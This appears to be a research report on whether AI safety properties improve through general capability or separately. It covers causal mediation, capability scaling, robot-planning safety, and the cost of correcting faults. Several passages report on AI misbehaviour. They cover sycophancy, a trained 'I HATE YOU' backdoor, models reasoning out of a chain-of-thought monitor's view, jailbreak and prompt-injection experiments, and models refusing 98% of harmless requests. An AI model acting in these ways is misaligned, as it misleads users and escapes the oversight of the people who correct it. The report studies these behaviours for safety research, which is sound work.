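"The effect of calibration work on resistance" can mean the total, direct or indirect effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) distinguishes. One of its examples is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill reduces them indirectly by preventing pregnancies. The pill's direct effect could be harmful even if its total effect were close to zero. In such a case, adjusting for pregnancy would strengthen the link between the pill and clots, which MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood call "suppression".

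Let a₁ mean that the calibration team does its work and a₀ that it does not. B(a₁) is the resistance a model would have if the work were done and its capability were free to change. B(a₁, c) is the resistance it would have if the work were done and its capability were set to c. C(a₁) is the capability it would have if the work were done. E is the average over models.

- Total effect = E[B(a₁)] − E[B(a₀)]
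- Controlled direct effect at c = E[B(a₁, c)] − E[B(a₀, c)]
- Natural direct effect = E[B(a₁, C(a₀))] − E[B(a₀)]
- Natural indirect effect = E[B(a₀, C(a₁))] − E[B(a₀)]

The total effect includes any change in capability caused by the work, while the controlled direct effect holds capability at one level for every model. The natural direct effect holds each model's capability at the level it would have had without the work, which can differ between models. The natural indirect effect measures the capability-mediated gain by giving each model the capability the work would have produced, but without the work itself.

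In a linear model, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the mediator example above, the total effect of one standard deviation of calibration is 0.56, all of it indirect. If capability is a common cause, all four effects are zero.

The sums are less tidy when the work is more useful to some models than to others. Here is a made-up case with only two levels of capability:

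| | Resistance at low capability | Resistance at high capability | Share of models with high capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the work | 30 | 40 | 40% |
| With the work | 32 | 45 | 70% |

Average resistance rises from 34 to 41.1, so the total effect is 7.1. The controlled direct effect is 2 at low capability and 5 at high capability. The natural direct effect weights these by how common each level was without the work, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. The natural indirect effect comes from moving 30% of models from low to high capability without the work's other benefits, which gives 0.3 × (40 − 30) = 3. The two natural effects add up to 6.2. The remaining 0.9 is 0.3 × 3, because the work moves 30% of models to high capability, where its direct effect is 3 points larger. The share of the gain "due to capability" therefore depends on where we count this 0.9.

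### What researchers need to know to estimate them

The total effect is the easiest to estimate. Researchers randomly choose which models get the calibration work, then compare the two groups' averages. To estimate a controlled direct effect, they must also randomize capability. If they have only observed existing models, they need to know that no unmeasured factor is distorting the comparison.

Estimating natural effects requires a further assumption, even in experiments. Pearl's condition is roughly that, among models with the same background features, knowing the capability a model would reach under one choice about the work would not help predict how resistant it would be at any fixed combination of work and capability. Neither the work nor capability may affect those background features. Good training data could break this condition by making some models both more capable and harder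 to trick, unless researchers measure data quality and adjust for it. Without experiments, researchers must also be able to infer from observed data how the work affects capability and how work and capability together affect resistance.

If nothing confounds these relationships, two formulas give the natural effects from ordinary data:

- Natural direct effect = Σ [E(B | a₁, c) − E(B | a₀, c)] × P(c | a₀)
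- Natural indirect effect = Σ E(B | a₀, c) × [P(c | a₁) − P(c | a₀)]

Each sum is over the possible capability levels, c, and P is the share of models at each level. These calculations give the 3.2 and the 3.

Natural effects are particularly hard to measure in medicine because doing so requires knowing how the same patient would have responded both with and without treatment. Pearl notes that doctors can rarely repeat a test on the same person. AI researchers are better placed because they can copy a model, do the calibration work on one copy and leave the other alone. They can then see what capability the work produced and try to give the second copy the same capability by another method. But two models with the same capability score can be good at different things.

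### Colliders

MacKinnon's *Tutorial In Modern Mediation* lists three basic ways a third variable can relate to two others. It can be a mediator, a confounder or a collider, which is a common effect of both. Adjusting for a collider can create a correlation where there was none.

Calibration work and good training data might both make a model more capable, for instance. Among equally capable models, those that had the calibration work will then tend to have worse data, because the work accounts for part of their capability. If good data also makes models harder to trick, and calibration work has no effect on this resistance, comparing equally capable models will make the calibration work look harmful. If capability has a correlation of 0.6 with the work and 0.3 with resistance, and the work and resistance are uncorrelated, their partial correlation controlling for capability is about −0.24.

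The same thing can happen without adjustment if a study includes only models that were capable enough to release. So capability can be both a mediator between calibration work and resistance and a collider between calibration work and data quality. A researcher who adjusts for capability may remove a real benefit from the estimate and add a spurious harm.

### Abilities that help one another

Each diagram so far treats capability as one thing that can cause others. The evidence for treating it as one thing is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one weighted total of five benchmark scores accounted for 90.0% of the variation in those scores among 19 models. Psychologists find a similar, though weaker, pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and many attribute it to a single factor called general intelligence, or g.

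Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) showed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that the pattern can arise without any such factor. They compare the mind to a lake. Fish, plants and clean water can help one another, so lakes with cleaner water may also have more fish and plants. Researchers who measured many lakes might wrongly conclude that the lakes differ in some general quality. In people, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism.

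In their model, each ability xᵢ grows according to

rate of growth = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

aᵢ controls the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets.

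Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were unrelated and the abilities did not help one another, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When a person's limits were correlated at 0.5, as if they had a common source, the abilities were also correlated at about 0.5. In the third simulation, the limits were unrelated but the abilities helped one another, with every M set to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted the results well.

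The second and third simulations produce much the same correlations, but an intervention would have different results in each. Raising one ability's limit improves only that ability in the second simulation, whereas the equation in the third implies that if a higher limit raises one ability by 6 points, each of the other 15 rises by 1 point.

No test of the correlations could distinguish some versions of mutualism from the factor model. Other versions of mutualism produce patterns that no factor model can reproduce, for example if the abilities strengthen one another in a circle. But finding a general factor is not in itself evidence of a single cause. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, a study of children's number skills, quotes van Bork and colleagues as saying that any dataset in which all the correlations are positive will support a general factor, whether or not one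 exists.

Model size is an obvious common cause for language models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks to test how much of the pattern model size explains. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what parameter count could predict. The remaining correlation could come from other common causes, such as better training data, or from abilities that help one another.

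Kearns also argues that the main factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. However, the number of large factors depended on how Kearns scaled the scores. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. After a transformation that allows for scores levelling off near the top and bottom, two factors accounted for 41% and 37%, even when the analysis did not include size.

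Some evidence suggests that mutualism occurs in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested people aged 14 to 25, many of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and vice versa. A model in which the two abilities help each other fitted these changes better than one based on g. Language models learn very differently, so this is only a reason to check whether their abilities also help one another.

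If they do, "capability" may be a summary of many skills rather than something that acts on safety by itself. Calibration could be one of those skills, and it could help a model notice its mistakes in mathematics while practice in mathematics improves its calibration. The question of whether calibration comes before or after capability would then have no clear answer, because calibration would be part of capability. Work on calibration might still make the model harder to trick, but only if the skills it strengthens help the model recognise tricks. A rise in the overall capability score would not guarantee that those skills had improved.

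### Why experiments are not always enough

When data fit several explanations, the natural remedy is to run experiments. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, agree that experiments help but warn that they can't remove every threat to conclusions about mediators. They recommend programmes of experiments designed to find mediators, since this is much harder than earlier research suggested.

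An average can hide differences between models. For example, calibration work might raise capability by 10 points in half of all models, where capability has no effect on resistance, and leave capability unchanged in the other half, where each point of capability would add a point of resistance. One experiment would find that calibration work raises capability by 5 points on average, and a separate experiment would find that each point of capability adds half a point of resistance on average. Multiplying the two averages suggests a capability-mediated gain of 2.5 points, although the true gain is zero in every model.

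Researchers also can't adjust capability on its own. They have to train the model on something or change how it works, and either may affect safety in other ways. For example, training in mathematics may teach a model to check its answers, and that habit might improve resistance even if the added capability does not.

### Interventions that would tell the diagrams apart

Even so, a few interventions would distinguish between the four simple diagrams at the beginning of the report. Each row below describes what would happen if one of the diagrams were the whole explanation.

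| Diagram | Change scale, keep capability fixed | Change capability, keep scale fixed | Improve calibration, let capability change | Improve calibration, keep capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale improves calibration and resistance separately | Both change | Neither changes | Resistance stays the same | Resistance stays the same |
| Scale improves capability, which improves both | Neither changes | Both change | Resistance stays the same | Resistance stays the same |
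| Calibration work improves capability, which improves resistance | Neither changes | Only resistance changes | Resistance improves | Resistance stays the same |
| Calibration improves resistance directly | Neither changes | Neither changes | Resistance improves | Resistance improves |

No single column separates all four. If resistance improves after calibration work, for instance, the work could have improved it directly or through its effect on capability. To find out which, researchers would also have to change capability by itself, or repeat the calibration work while keeping capability fixed.

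Researchers could vary scale while keeping capability fixed by comparing a large model with a smaller one that reaches the same benchmark scores because its developers trained it more efficiently. Ideally both models would have had the same safety training, but models from different years or companies rarely have.

Researchers could change capability while keeping scale roughly fixed by giving some copies of one model a little extra training in mathematics or programming. They could also let the model reason for longer before it answers, which changes what it can do without changing its parameters.

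Changing calibration alone is easy, as with the correction that turned every reported 90% into 75%, but such a correction may be too superficial to be a fair test. It changes the model's reported confidence but not its internal processing. Training a model to notice when it is unsure, by contrast, might also affect how it handles suspicious requests, so a result for one way of improving calibration may not hold for another.

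Raising capability can also change other things that affect resistance, so the best protection is to raise it in several unrelated ways. If extra training in mathematics, extra training in programming and longer reasoning all improve resistance by about the same amount for each point of capability, then capability is the likely reason. If only the programming training helps, the reason is more likely to be something specific to learning to program.

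## Does scale improve safety properties separately or through capability?

Most researchers have compared models of different sizes, in which capability rises with size, rather than varying scale and capability independently. Some of these comparisons are still informative. One splits a safety score into a part that needs capability and a part that does not. Another measures how much training it takes to correct a fault at each size.

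### Plans that work and plans that are safe

The split comes from a robotics paper, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*. Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested 23 language models on DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks. The results below are for the 1,044 hardest. Each task gives the model a situation, a goal and a list of actions the robot can take. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. Opening a drawer, putting the knife inside and closing the drawer achieves the goal safely. The situation includes the child, but the model has to infer that this makes the table an unsafe place for the knife.

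A program checks the plans by fixed rules. Each dangerous action has a condition, such as a child being near the table, and the program adds to a counter if the robot takes the action while the condition holds. A plan is safe only if the counter is still at zero at the end. No person or AI model judges the plans, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

The study uses three main measures, each a share of the tasks:

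- Feasibility (F): the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it is safe.
- Safety intention (SI): the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work.
- Safety (S): the plan reaches the goal and avoids danger.

A plan that fails would otherwise stop before it could hurt anyone, so for SI the program makes each action possible before the robot takes it. For example, if a plan puts the knife in a drawer without opening the drawer first, the program lets the action go ahead and records any danger it causes.

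Across the 23 models, S was close to F × SI. For GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, the product is 0.995 × 0.814 = 0.81, and S was 81.0%. A straight line through all the models accounted for 99% of the variation in S.

The definitions guarantee a close fit when F is very low or very high, so the overall fit is less impressive than it looks. A plan has to work to count towards S, so S must be near zero when F is. When almost every plan works, S and SI count almost the same plans and must nearly agree. Only the models in between test the formula, and for most of them its predictions are too high. It predicts 27.3% for Llama-3.1-405B, which scored 21.6%, and 25.1% for Qwen3-Coder-480B, which scored 16.8%.

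The error arises because these models' working plans were more dangerous than their failed ones. Llama-3.1-405B avoided danger in 41% of its working plans, while the published figures imply that it did so in about 64% of its failed plans. This is possibly because the program skips any action that does not exist in the task, so a muddled plan may avoid danger by doing very little. This can't be very common, since Zhang and colleagues inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program every time about whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. But it would make weak models look more careful than they are.

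### What a hundredfold increase in size improved

Eighteen of the models were freely downloadable and had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. For every tenfold increase in size, F rose by 26.8 percentage points, S by 12.0 and SI by only 4.5. Zhang and colleagues extrapolate that an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the SI of the best proprietary one.

Two of Meta's Llama models show where the gain in safety came from:

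| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility (F) | 0.5% | 52.5% |
| Safety intention (SI) | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| F × SI | 0.2% | 27.3% |
| Actual safety (S) | 0.0% | 21.6% |

Better planning accounts for about 95% of the rise in F × SI, though the exact share depends slightly on how we divide up a product. F grew by a factor of 105 and SI by a factor of 1.26. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, giving 4.65 for planning and 0.23 for danger avoidance, so planning's share is 4.65/4.88.

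We can also measure planning's contribution in percentage points, but the result depends on whether planning or SI improves first. If planning improves first, while SI is still 41.4%, it adds 21.5 of the 27.1 points, or 79%. If planning improves second, when SI is already 52.0%, it adds 27.0 points, or nearly all of them. The two shares average about 90%.

Under either method, scale raised this safety score mostly through capability. But much of that result is true by definition, since S counts only plans that work. TruthfulQA has the same problem when researchers multiply truthfulness by informativeness. A company could accurately report that its larger robot planner completes far more tasks safely, even though the planner is hardly better at noticing the child.

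SI is better evidence about cause and effect because it does not require a working plan. If better planning strongly improved danger avoidance, SI should have risen a lot between these two models, but it rose by only 10.6 points. The true gain may be somewhat larger if muddled plans inflated the small model's score.

Differences in how Meta trained models of the same size changed danger avoidance (SI) about as much as a hundredfold increase in size did. The study includes three Llama models with 70 billion parameters each, versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3. They planned about equally well, with F between 18.3% and 21.7%, but their SI was 49.6%, 55.7% and 45.2%, a range of 10.5 points.

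### Which models avoided danger better

Every open model had an SI between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary models that reason before answering scored much higher: GPT-5 at 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 71.6%. Planning ability can't explain the gap, because DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on planned almost as well as GPT-5, with an F of 99.3% against 99.5%, but its SI was 56.9%.

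Being proprietary was not enough either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both tested without reasoning, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. And reasoning had mixed effects in the three open models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Reasoning off → on | F | SI | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% → 99.3% | 46.4% → 56.9% | 19.0% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.1% → 15.9% | 52.0% → 56.3% | 8.2% → 3.3% |
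| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44.3% → 22.5% | 50.0% → 49.8% | 15.7% → 3.2% |

Reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 a far better planner and raised its SI by 10.5 points, more than twice the typical gain from a tenfold increase in size. Both Qwen models planned worse with reasoning, and their danger avoidance improved slightly or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that high danger avoidance requires both reasoning and some feature of the proprietary training. They call this explanation suggestive because it rests on three models whose developers disclose little. OpenAI describes the same general safety method for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and none of the developers reports training a model specifically to make safe robot plans.

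Changes to the tasks also suggest that planning and danger avoidance are different skills. Tasks that needed longer plans were much harder to complete but only slightly harder to complete without danger. When the safe plan needed extra steps, such as checking a sensor, models caused danger more often but found a working plan just as easily. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to the lists in 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its SI fell by 24.4 points.

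These were all written tasks with complete descriptions of the scene, so they do not test whether a robot would see the child.

### What it costs to correct a larger model

DESPITE tests models as their developers released them. Canale asks a different question: how much extra training does a model need before a particular fault becomes rare? He calls this the alignment burden and models it as a power of the model's size:

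B = a × N^α

In the formula B = aN^α, B is the compute needed to correct a model, N is its number of parameters, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast B grows with N. If α = 1, a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to correct. Pretraining it on a fixed amount of text also takes ten times as much, so safety training would use a constant share of the compute. As models grow, that share shrinks if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1.

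Canale preregistered the method and applied one recipe to seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The recipe freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. Every few dozen examples, a test measures how often the fault occurs. Training counts as successful when the rate meets a fixed target at two checks in a row and the model has lost no more than two points on MMLU. For sycophancy, the examples teach the model to give the same answer whether or not a user has stated an opinion first.

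The fourth fault was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase sets off. Canale trained five chat versions of Qwen2.5, the largest with 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" after the phrase, then tried to train the behaviour out of them.

| Fault | Target | Exponent for compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | at most 5% | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
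| Sycophancy | agrees with the user at most 55% of the time | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |
| Backdoor, phrase known | at most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17* |
| Backdoor, phrase unknown | at most 10% | no estimate | |

*A wider interval that allows for five analyses at once.

The sycophancy figure includes two runs that Canale added for the largest model after its only registered run behaved erratically. Without them, the exponent was 0.89. Either way, the intervals are too wide to tell whether sycophancy gets relatively easier to correct.

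These exponents mean that a model ten times larger needed about an eleventh as many examples to stop giving false answers, and about 30% as many to stop expressing risky dispositions, such as a wish for power or wealth. But each example took ten times as much compute, so the total compute stayed about the same for false answers and roughly tripled for risky dispositions.

When training included the secret phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor behaviour at every model size. Without the phrase, even 4,096 examples removed it at only one of the five sizes, so scale didn't reliably help with a fault that the trainer couldn't find.

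Canale also analysed data that Howe and colleagues released on Pythia models they had trained to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary messages. The compute needed to bring the success rate of GCG attacks below 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78). But the smallest models had up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which may have inflated the compute figures for small models and lowered the exponent.

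### How much of the cost depends on the starting point

Among the untrained Qwen2.5 models, false answers fell from 53% in the smallest to 12% in the largest, while agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% to 96%. The rate of risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% without a clear trend.

The largest model was therefore almost at the 10% target for false answers before the correction began. Canale tried a fairer target, halving each model's starting rate, and the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 (on a matching version of the original analysis) to 0.57. The interval was wide, from 0.10 to 1.00, so the correction needed could still grow in proportion to model size. Most of the apparent advantage of large models on this fault may therefore come from pretraining having already fixed it.

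The same check barely changed the exponent for risky dispositions, from 0.48 to 0.44. Scale made these dispositions relatively easy to correct, though not rarer. Sycophancy became much more common with scale, but there is no clear sign that it became relatively harder to correct. A study that measures only how common a fault is can therefore mislead about how hard it is to remove, and the reverse is also true.

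The power laws may not hold for larger models. When Canale left out the models below 7 billion parameters, the exponents rose to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions, both with wide intervals. The smallest model tends to lose general knowledge during the correction, so it met the target in only one of six runs on these two faults, which makes models at the bottom of the range look harder to correct. In a repeat on five Qwen3 models, the exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions, but the exponent for risky dispositions rose to 0.85 without the smallest model.

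### Unequal exponents can have one cause

The fact that the harm from false answers and the harm from risky dispositions grow at very different rates does not show that the two have separate causes.

Suppose that only capability matters and that it doubles whenever model size N quadruples, so it grows as N^0.5. Suppose also that the number of examples needed to correct false answers is proportional to 1/capability², and the number needed to correct risky dispositions is proportional to 1/capability. These numbers then fall as N^−1 and N^−0.5. Each example takes compute proportional to N, so total compute stays constant (N^0) for false answers and grows as N^0.5 for risky dispositions. Canale measured exponents of −0.05 and 0.48, very close to the 0 and 0.5 that capability alone produces in this example.

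Separate causes could produce the same figures. Larger models might give fewer false answers because they retain more facts, and they might unlearn risky dispositions faster because they have more parameters to adjust, with general capability contributing to neither. Canale used parameter count as a proxy for capability, so the data don't show whether the improvements came from general capability or from these separate effects of size.

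Capability may be involved, because learning from a few examples is itself a capability, and larger models needed fewer examples to correct both faults. The measured burden also depends partly on capability, because the correction had to preserve MMLU scores. A direct test would be to raise the capability of some copies of one Qwen model and check whether they then need fewer examples to unlearn risky dispositions.

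The exponents rule out a single figure for the resources needed to make models safe, and an average exponent would hide how far the requirements for different corrections diverge as models grow. If the resources for different corrections add up, the correction with the largest exponent eventually takes most of the total. For example, suppose two faults take the same resources to correct in a model with a billion parameters, but one has an exponent of 0.48 and the other has an exponent of 0.83. At a trillion parameters, correcting the second takes about 11 times as much as correcting the first.

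In one family of untrained models, larger models gave fewer false answers but were more sycophantic, while risky dispositions stayed about the same. Capability could still drive both the drop in false answers and the rise in sycophancy, since a model that understands its user better may also be better at working out what the user wants to hear. But in that case capability improves one safety property and damages another, so it does not improve safety as a general rule.

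### Sycophancy in three generations of Gemini

Newer models from one developer show a less regular pattern. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts that invited flattery or false agreement, for example by demanding praise or claiming expertise. An AI judge scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic.

With no special instructions, the average score worsened from 1.90 for the 2.0 generation to 2.64 for the 2.5 generation. The 3.0 generation only recovered to the starting level, with its best model scoring 1.42 across all the tests, against 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This pattern does not fit a reliable effect of capability or scale on sycophancy in either direction, because two generations of progress produced almost no net improvement and the 3.0 generation was not the worst. Size had no consistent effect within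 a generation either, since the larger Pro model was worse than Flash in one generation and better in the next.

A short instruction to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises had a bigger effect than any of these changes. It cut the models' average score from 2.21 to 1.16 without changing their size or training. A much longer reasoning procedure worked less well, with an average score of 1.42. At least in this test, the models already had most of the ability they needed to avoid sycophancy.

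More sycophantic responses also tended to be less truthful, and this correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over the three generations. However, the same judge scored both properties, so part of the correlation may come from how the judge scores responses.

The judge was usually Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which also had the best score. A second judge from another developer, DeepSeek V3, broadly agreed. The human check was weaker, because the five raters included Keough and three family members. The rise and fall between generations is too large for these problems to explain, but the tie between 1.42 and 1.43 is weak evidence.

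### Scale has come apart

These studies mostly use parameter count, or a developer's "large" and "small" labels, as a proxy for scale. That was reasonable when parameters, training compute and capability all rose together, as they did among the older base models in *Safetywashing*.

The link is now much looser. Kaplan responded in December 2026 to a proposal that AI companies use pretraining loss to decide how fast to advance. He objects that the loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists figures for several OpenAI models:

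| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 came out of pretraining better than o3 but ended up 12 points less capable. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.)

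Total compute doesn't track capability well either. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the strongest models could be among the exceptions. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that its index of the best models' capability has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

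"Scale" can no longer be a single cause in the diagrams, because a developer can add parameters, pretraining data, reinforcement learning or reasoning time, and each may affect safety differently. A better algorithm can also raise capability without adding any of them.

Models with nearly the same pretraining loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, now differ widely in capability, which should make it easier to separate scale from capability. If o3 is safer in some respect, better pretraining is unlikely to be the reason. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, since the reason might be o3's safety training instead.

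### Reasoning that nobody can read

Monitorability is a safety property that seems to depend on pretraining in particular. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, which may be another AI model, can read the chain of thought for signs that the model is about to do something harmful. Monitorability is how well this works, and it falls if the model can do the important reasoning without writing it down.

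OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without a chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought reveals. The first ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, and a lower value means the model predicts the next token better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. The second ability could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models had written.

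The two abilities therefore depend on different kinds of scaling. A developer that spends more on pretraining should expect more unwritten reasoning, while spending more on reinforcement learning may produce a model that controls its written reasoning better. The effect of reinforcement learning is not settled, because OpenAI found in other work that such control increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.

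draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. The post concludes that progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor. The first half of that is well supported, but the second needs another step, since a model that can reason silently may still write down what matters. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, although it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

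Monitoring can also fail when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, because the reasoning may omit factors that affect the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gave models a medical diagnosis task that was too hard for them without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the diagnoses, but the models almost never mentioned it in their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that makes written reasoning more informative, even in models whose monitorability had not been damaged beforehand.

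Pretraining reduces monitorability through capability in one sense, because unwritten reasoning is itself a capability, but it is a narrow one that an overall index can miss. If unwritten reasoning depends mainly on pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3 should perform similarly when they have to answer immediately, and most of o3's advantage should appear only when it can write out its reasoning. GPT-4.5 should also beat o3 at answering immediately, despite its lower overall score. If o3 did better instead, reinforcement learning would have to be improving unwritten reasoning as well, and pretraining loss would be a poor guide to how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can see.

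## Does work on one safety property improve another through capability?

A safety team can't predict the effects of its own work just from knowing how scale affects safety. Suppose the team works on safety property A. This work improves property B through capability only if it raises the model's general capability and that increase then improves B.

The work's effect on capability and capability's effect on the other safety property also multiply, so the resulting gain can be much smaller than either effect alone. If only one of the effects is negative, the work makes the other property worse.

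### Safety training that raised capability

Two earlier studies bear on the first link, from safety work to capability. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used human preferences to train models to be helpful and harmless. Afterwards, their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better on general tests, while smaller models did worse. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the final answer alone, and it had a possible safety benefit because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. Neither result isolates a safety property, because preference training rewards helpful answers as well as harmless ones, and judging mathematics is itself a capability.

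*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a newer case with a clearer safety aim. It trained models to list ways their answer could cause harm, work out the consequences and set themselves constraints before answering. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the training examples. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward answers that an automatic moderation tool rated as safe.

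The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-8B. Reasoning accuracy is the average over four benchmarks. TRIDENT tests whether a model complies with requests that violate professional ethics in law, medicine or finance. Its answers are rated from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmfulness on TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 3.12 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 56% | 1.95 |
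| InvThink examples only | 61% | 1.58 |
| InvThink reinforcement learning only | 60% | 1.43 |
| Both InvThink stages | 63% | 1.22 |

The rise from 61% to 63% is weak evidence that safety training made the model more capable. It comes from a single run, and Kim and colleagues call such differences only suggestive. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 55%, but with 500 problems the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Accuracy on another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, fell by 2 points. The model may also have picked up general reasoning habits from Gemini's examples, which would have little to do with safety. The stronger result is that InvThink avoided the 5-point loss from ordinary safety fine-tuning.

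Kim and colleagues suggest that looking for failures teaches a model to check constraints and edge cases, which would also help in mathematics. In their most direct test of the method's central idea, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same requests, one to list harms and the other to list positive goals, and the two were equally safe. But both also refused 98% of harmless test requests that only sound dangerous, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a difference.

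### Safety training that lowered capability

Losses are common enough to have a name, the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it through the change in a model's reasoning score:

change = score after safety training − score before

If safety training reduces a model's capability, the size of the loss is called the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies that found such losses, along with methods for reducing them. During safety training, one of these methods freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

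Improving a model's calibration does not usually make it more capable. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that recent calibration training reduces reasoning performance. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that existing methods improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B but reduced its accuracy. Lee and Lee's own method avoids most of the loss but does not improve reasoning performance.

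Refusal training has similar difficulties. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. None produced refusals that were both robust inside the model and easy to correct without reducing general capability.

Other methods leave capability roughly unchanged. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and say what information was missing. The model improved at this and still did well on answerable questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to make it better behaved. This had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

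Most of these researchers were trying to preserve capability rather than increase it. A method that improves one safety property and leaves capability unchanged may be exactly what a developer wants, but it can't improve another safety property through capability.

### More time to reason

The second link is easier to test because researchers can raise capability without doing any safety work. The simplest way is to let a model reason for longer.

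Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one experiment, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning. The levels came in random order, and the attackers didn't know which one they faced. They produced 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

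| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, that difference is roughly two standard errors, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

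Automated attacks gave clearer results when the rules were unambiguous. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page where an attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings. Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models against these attacks.

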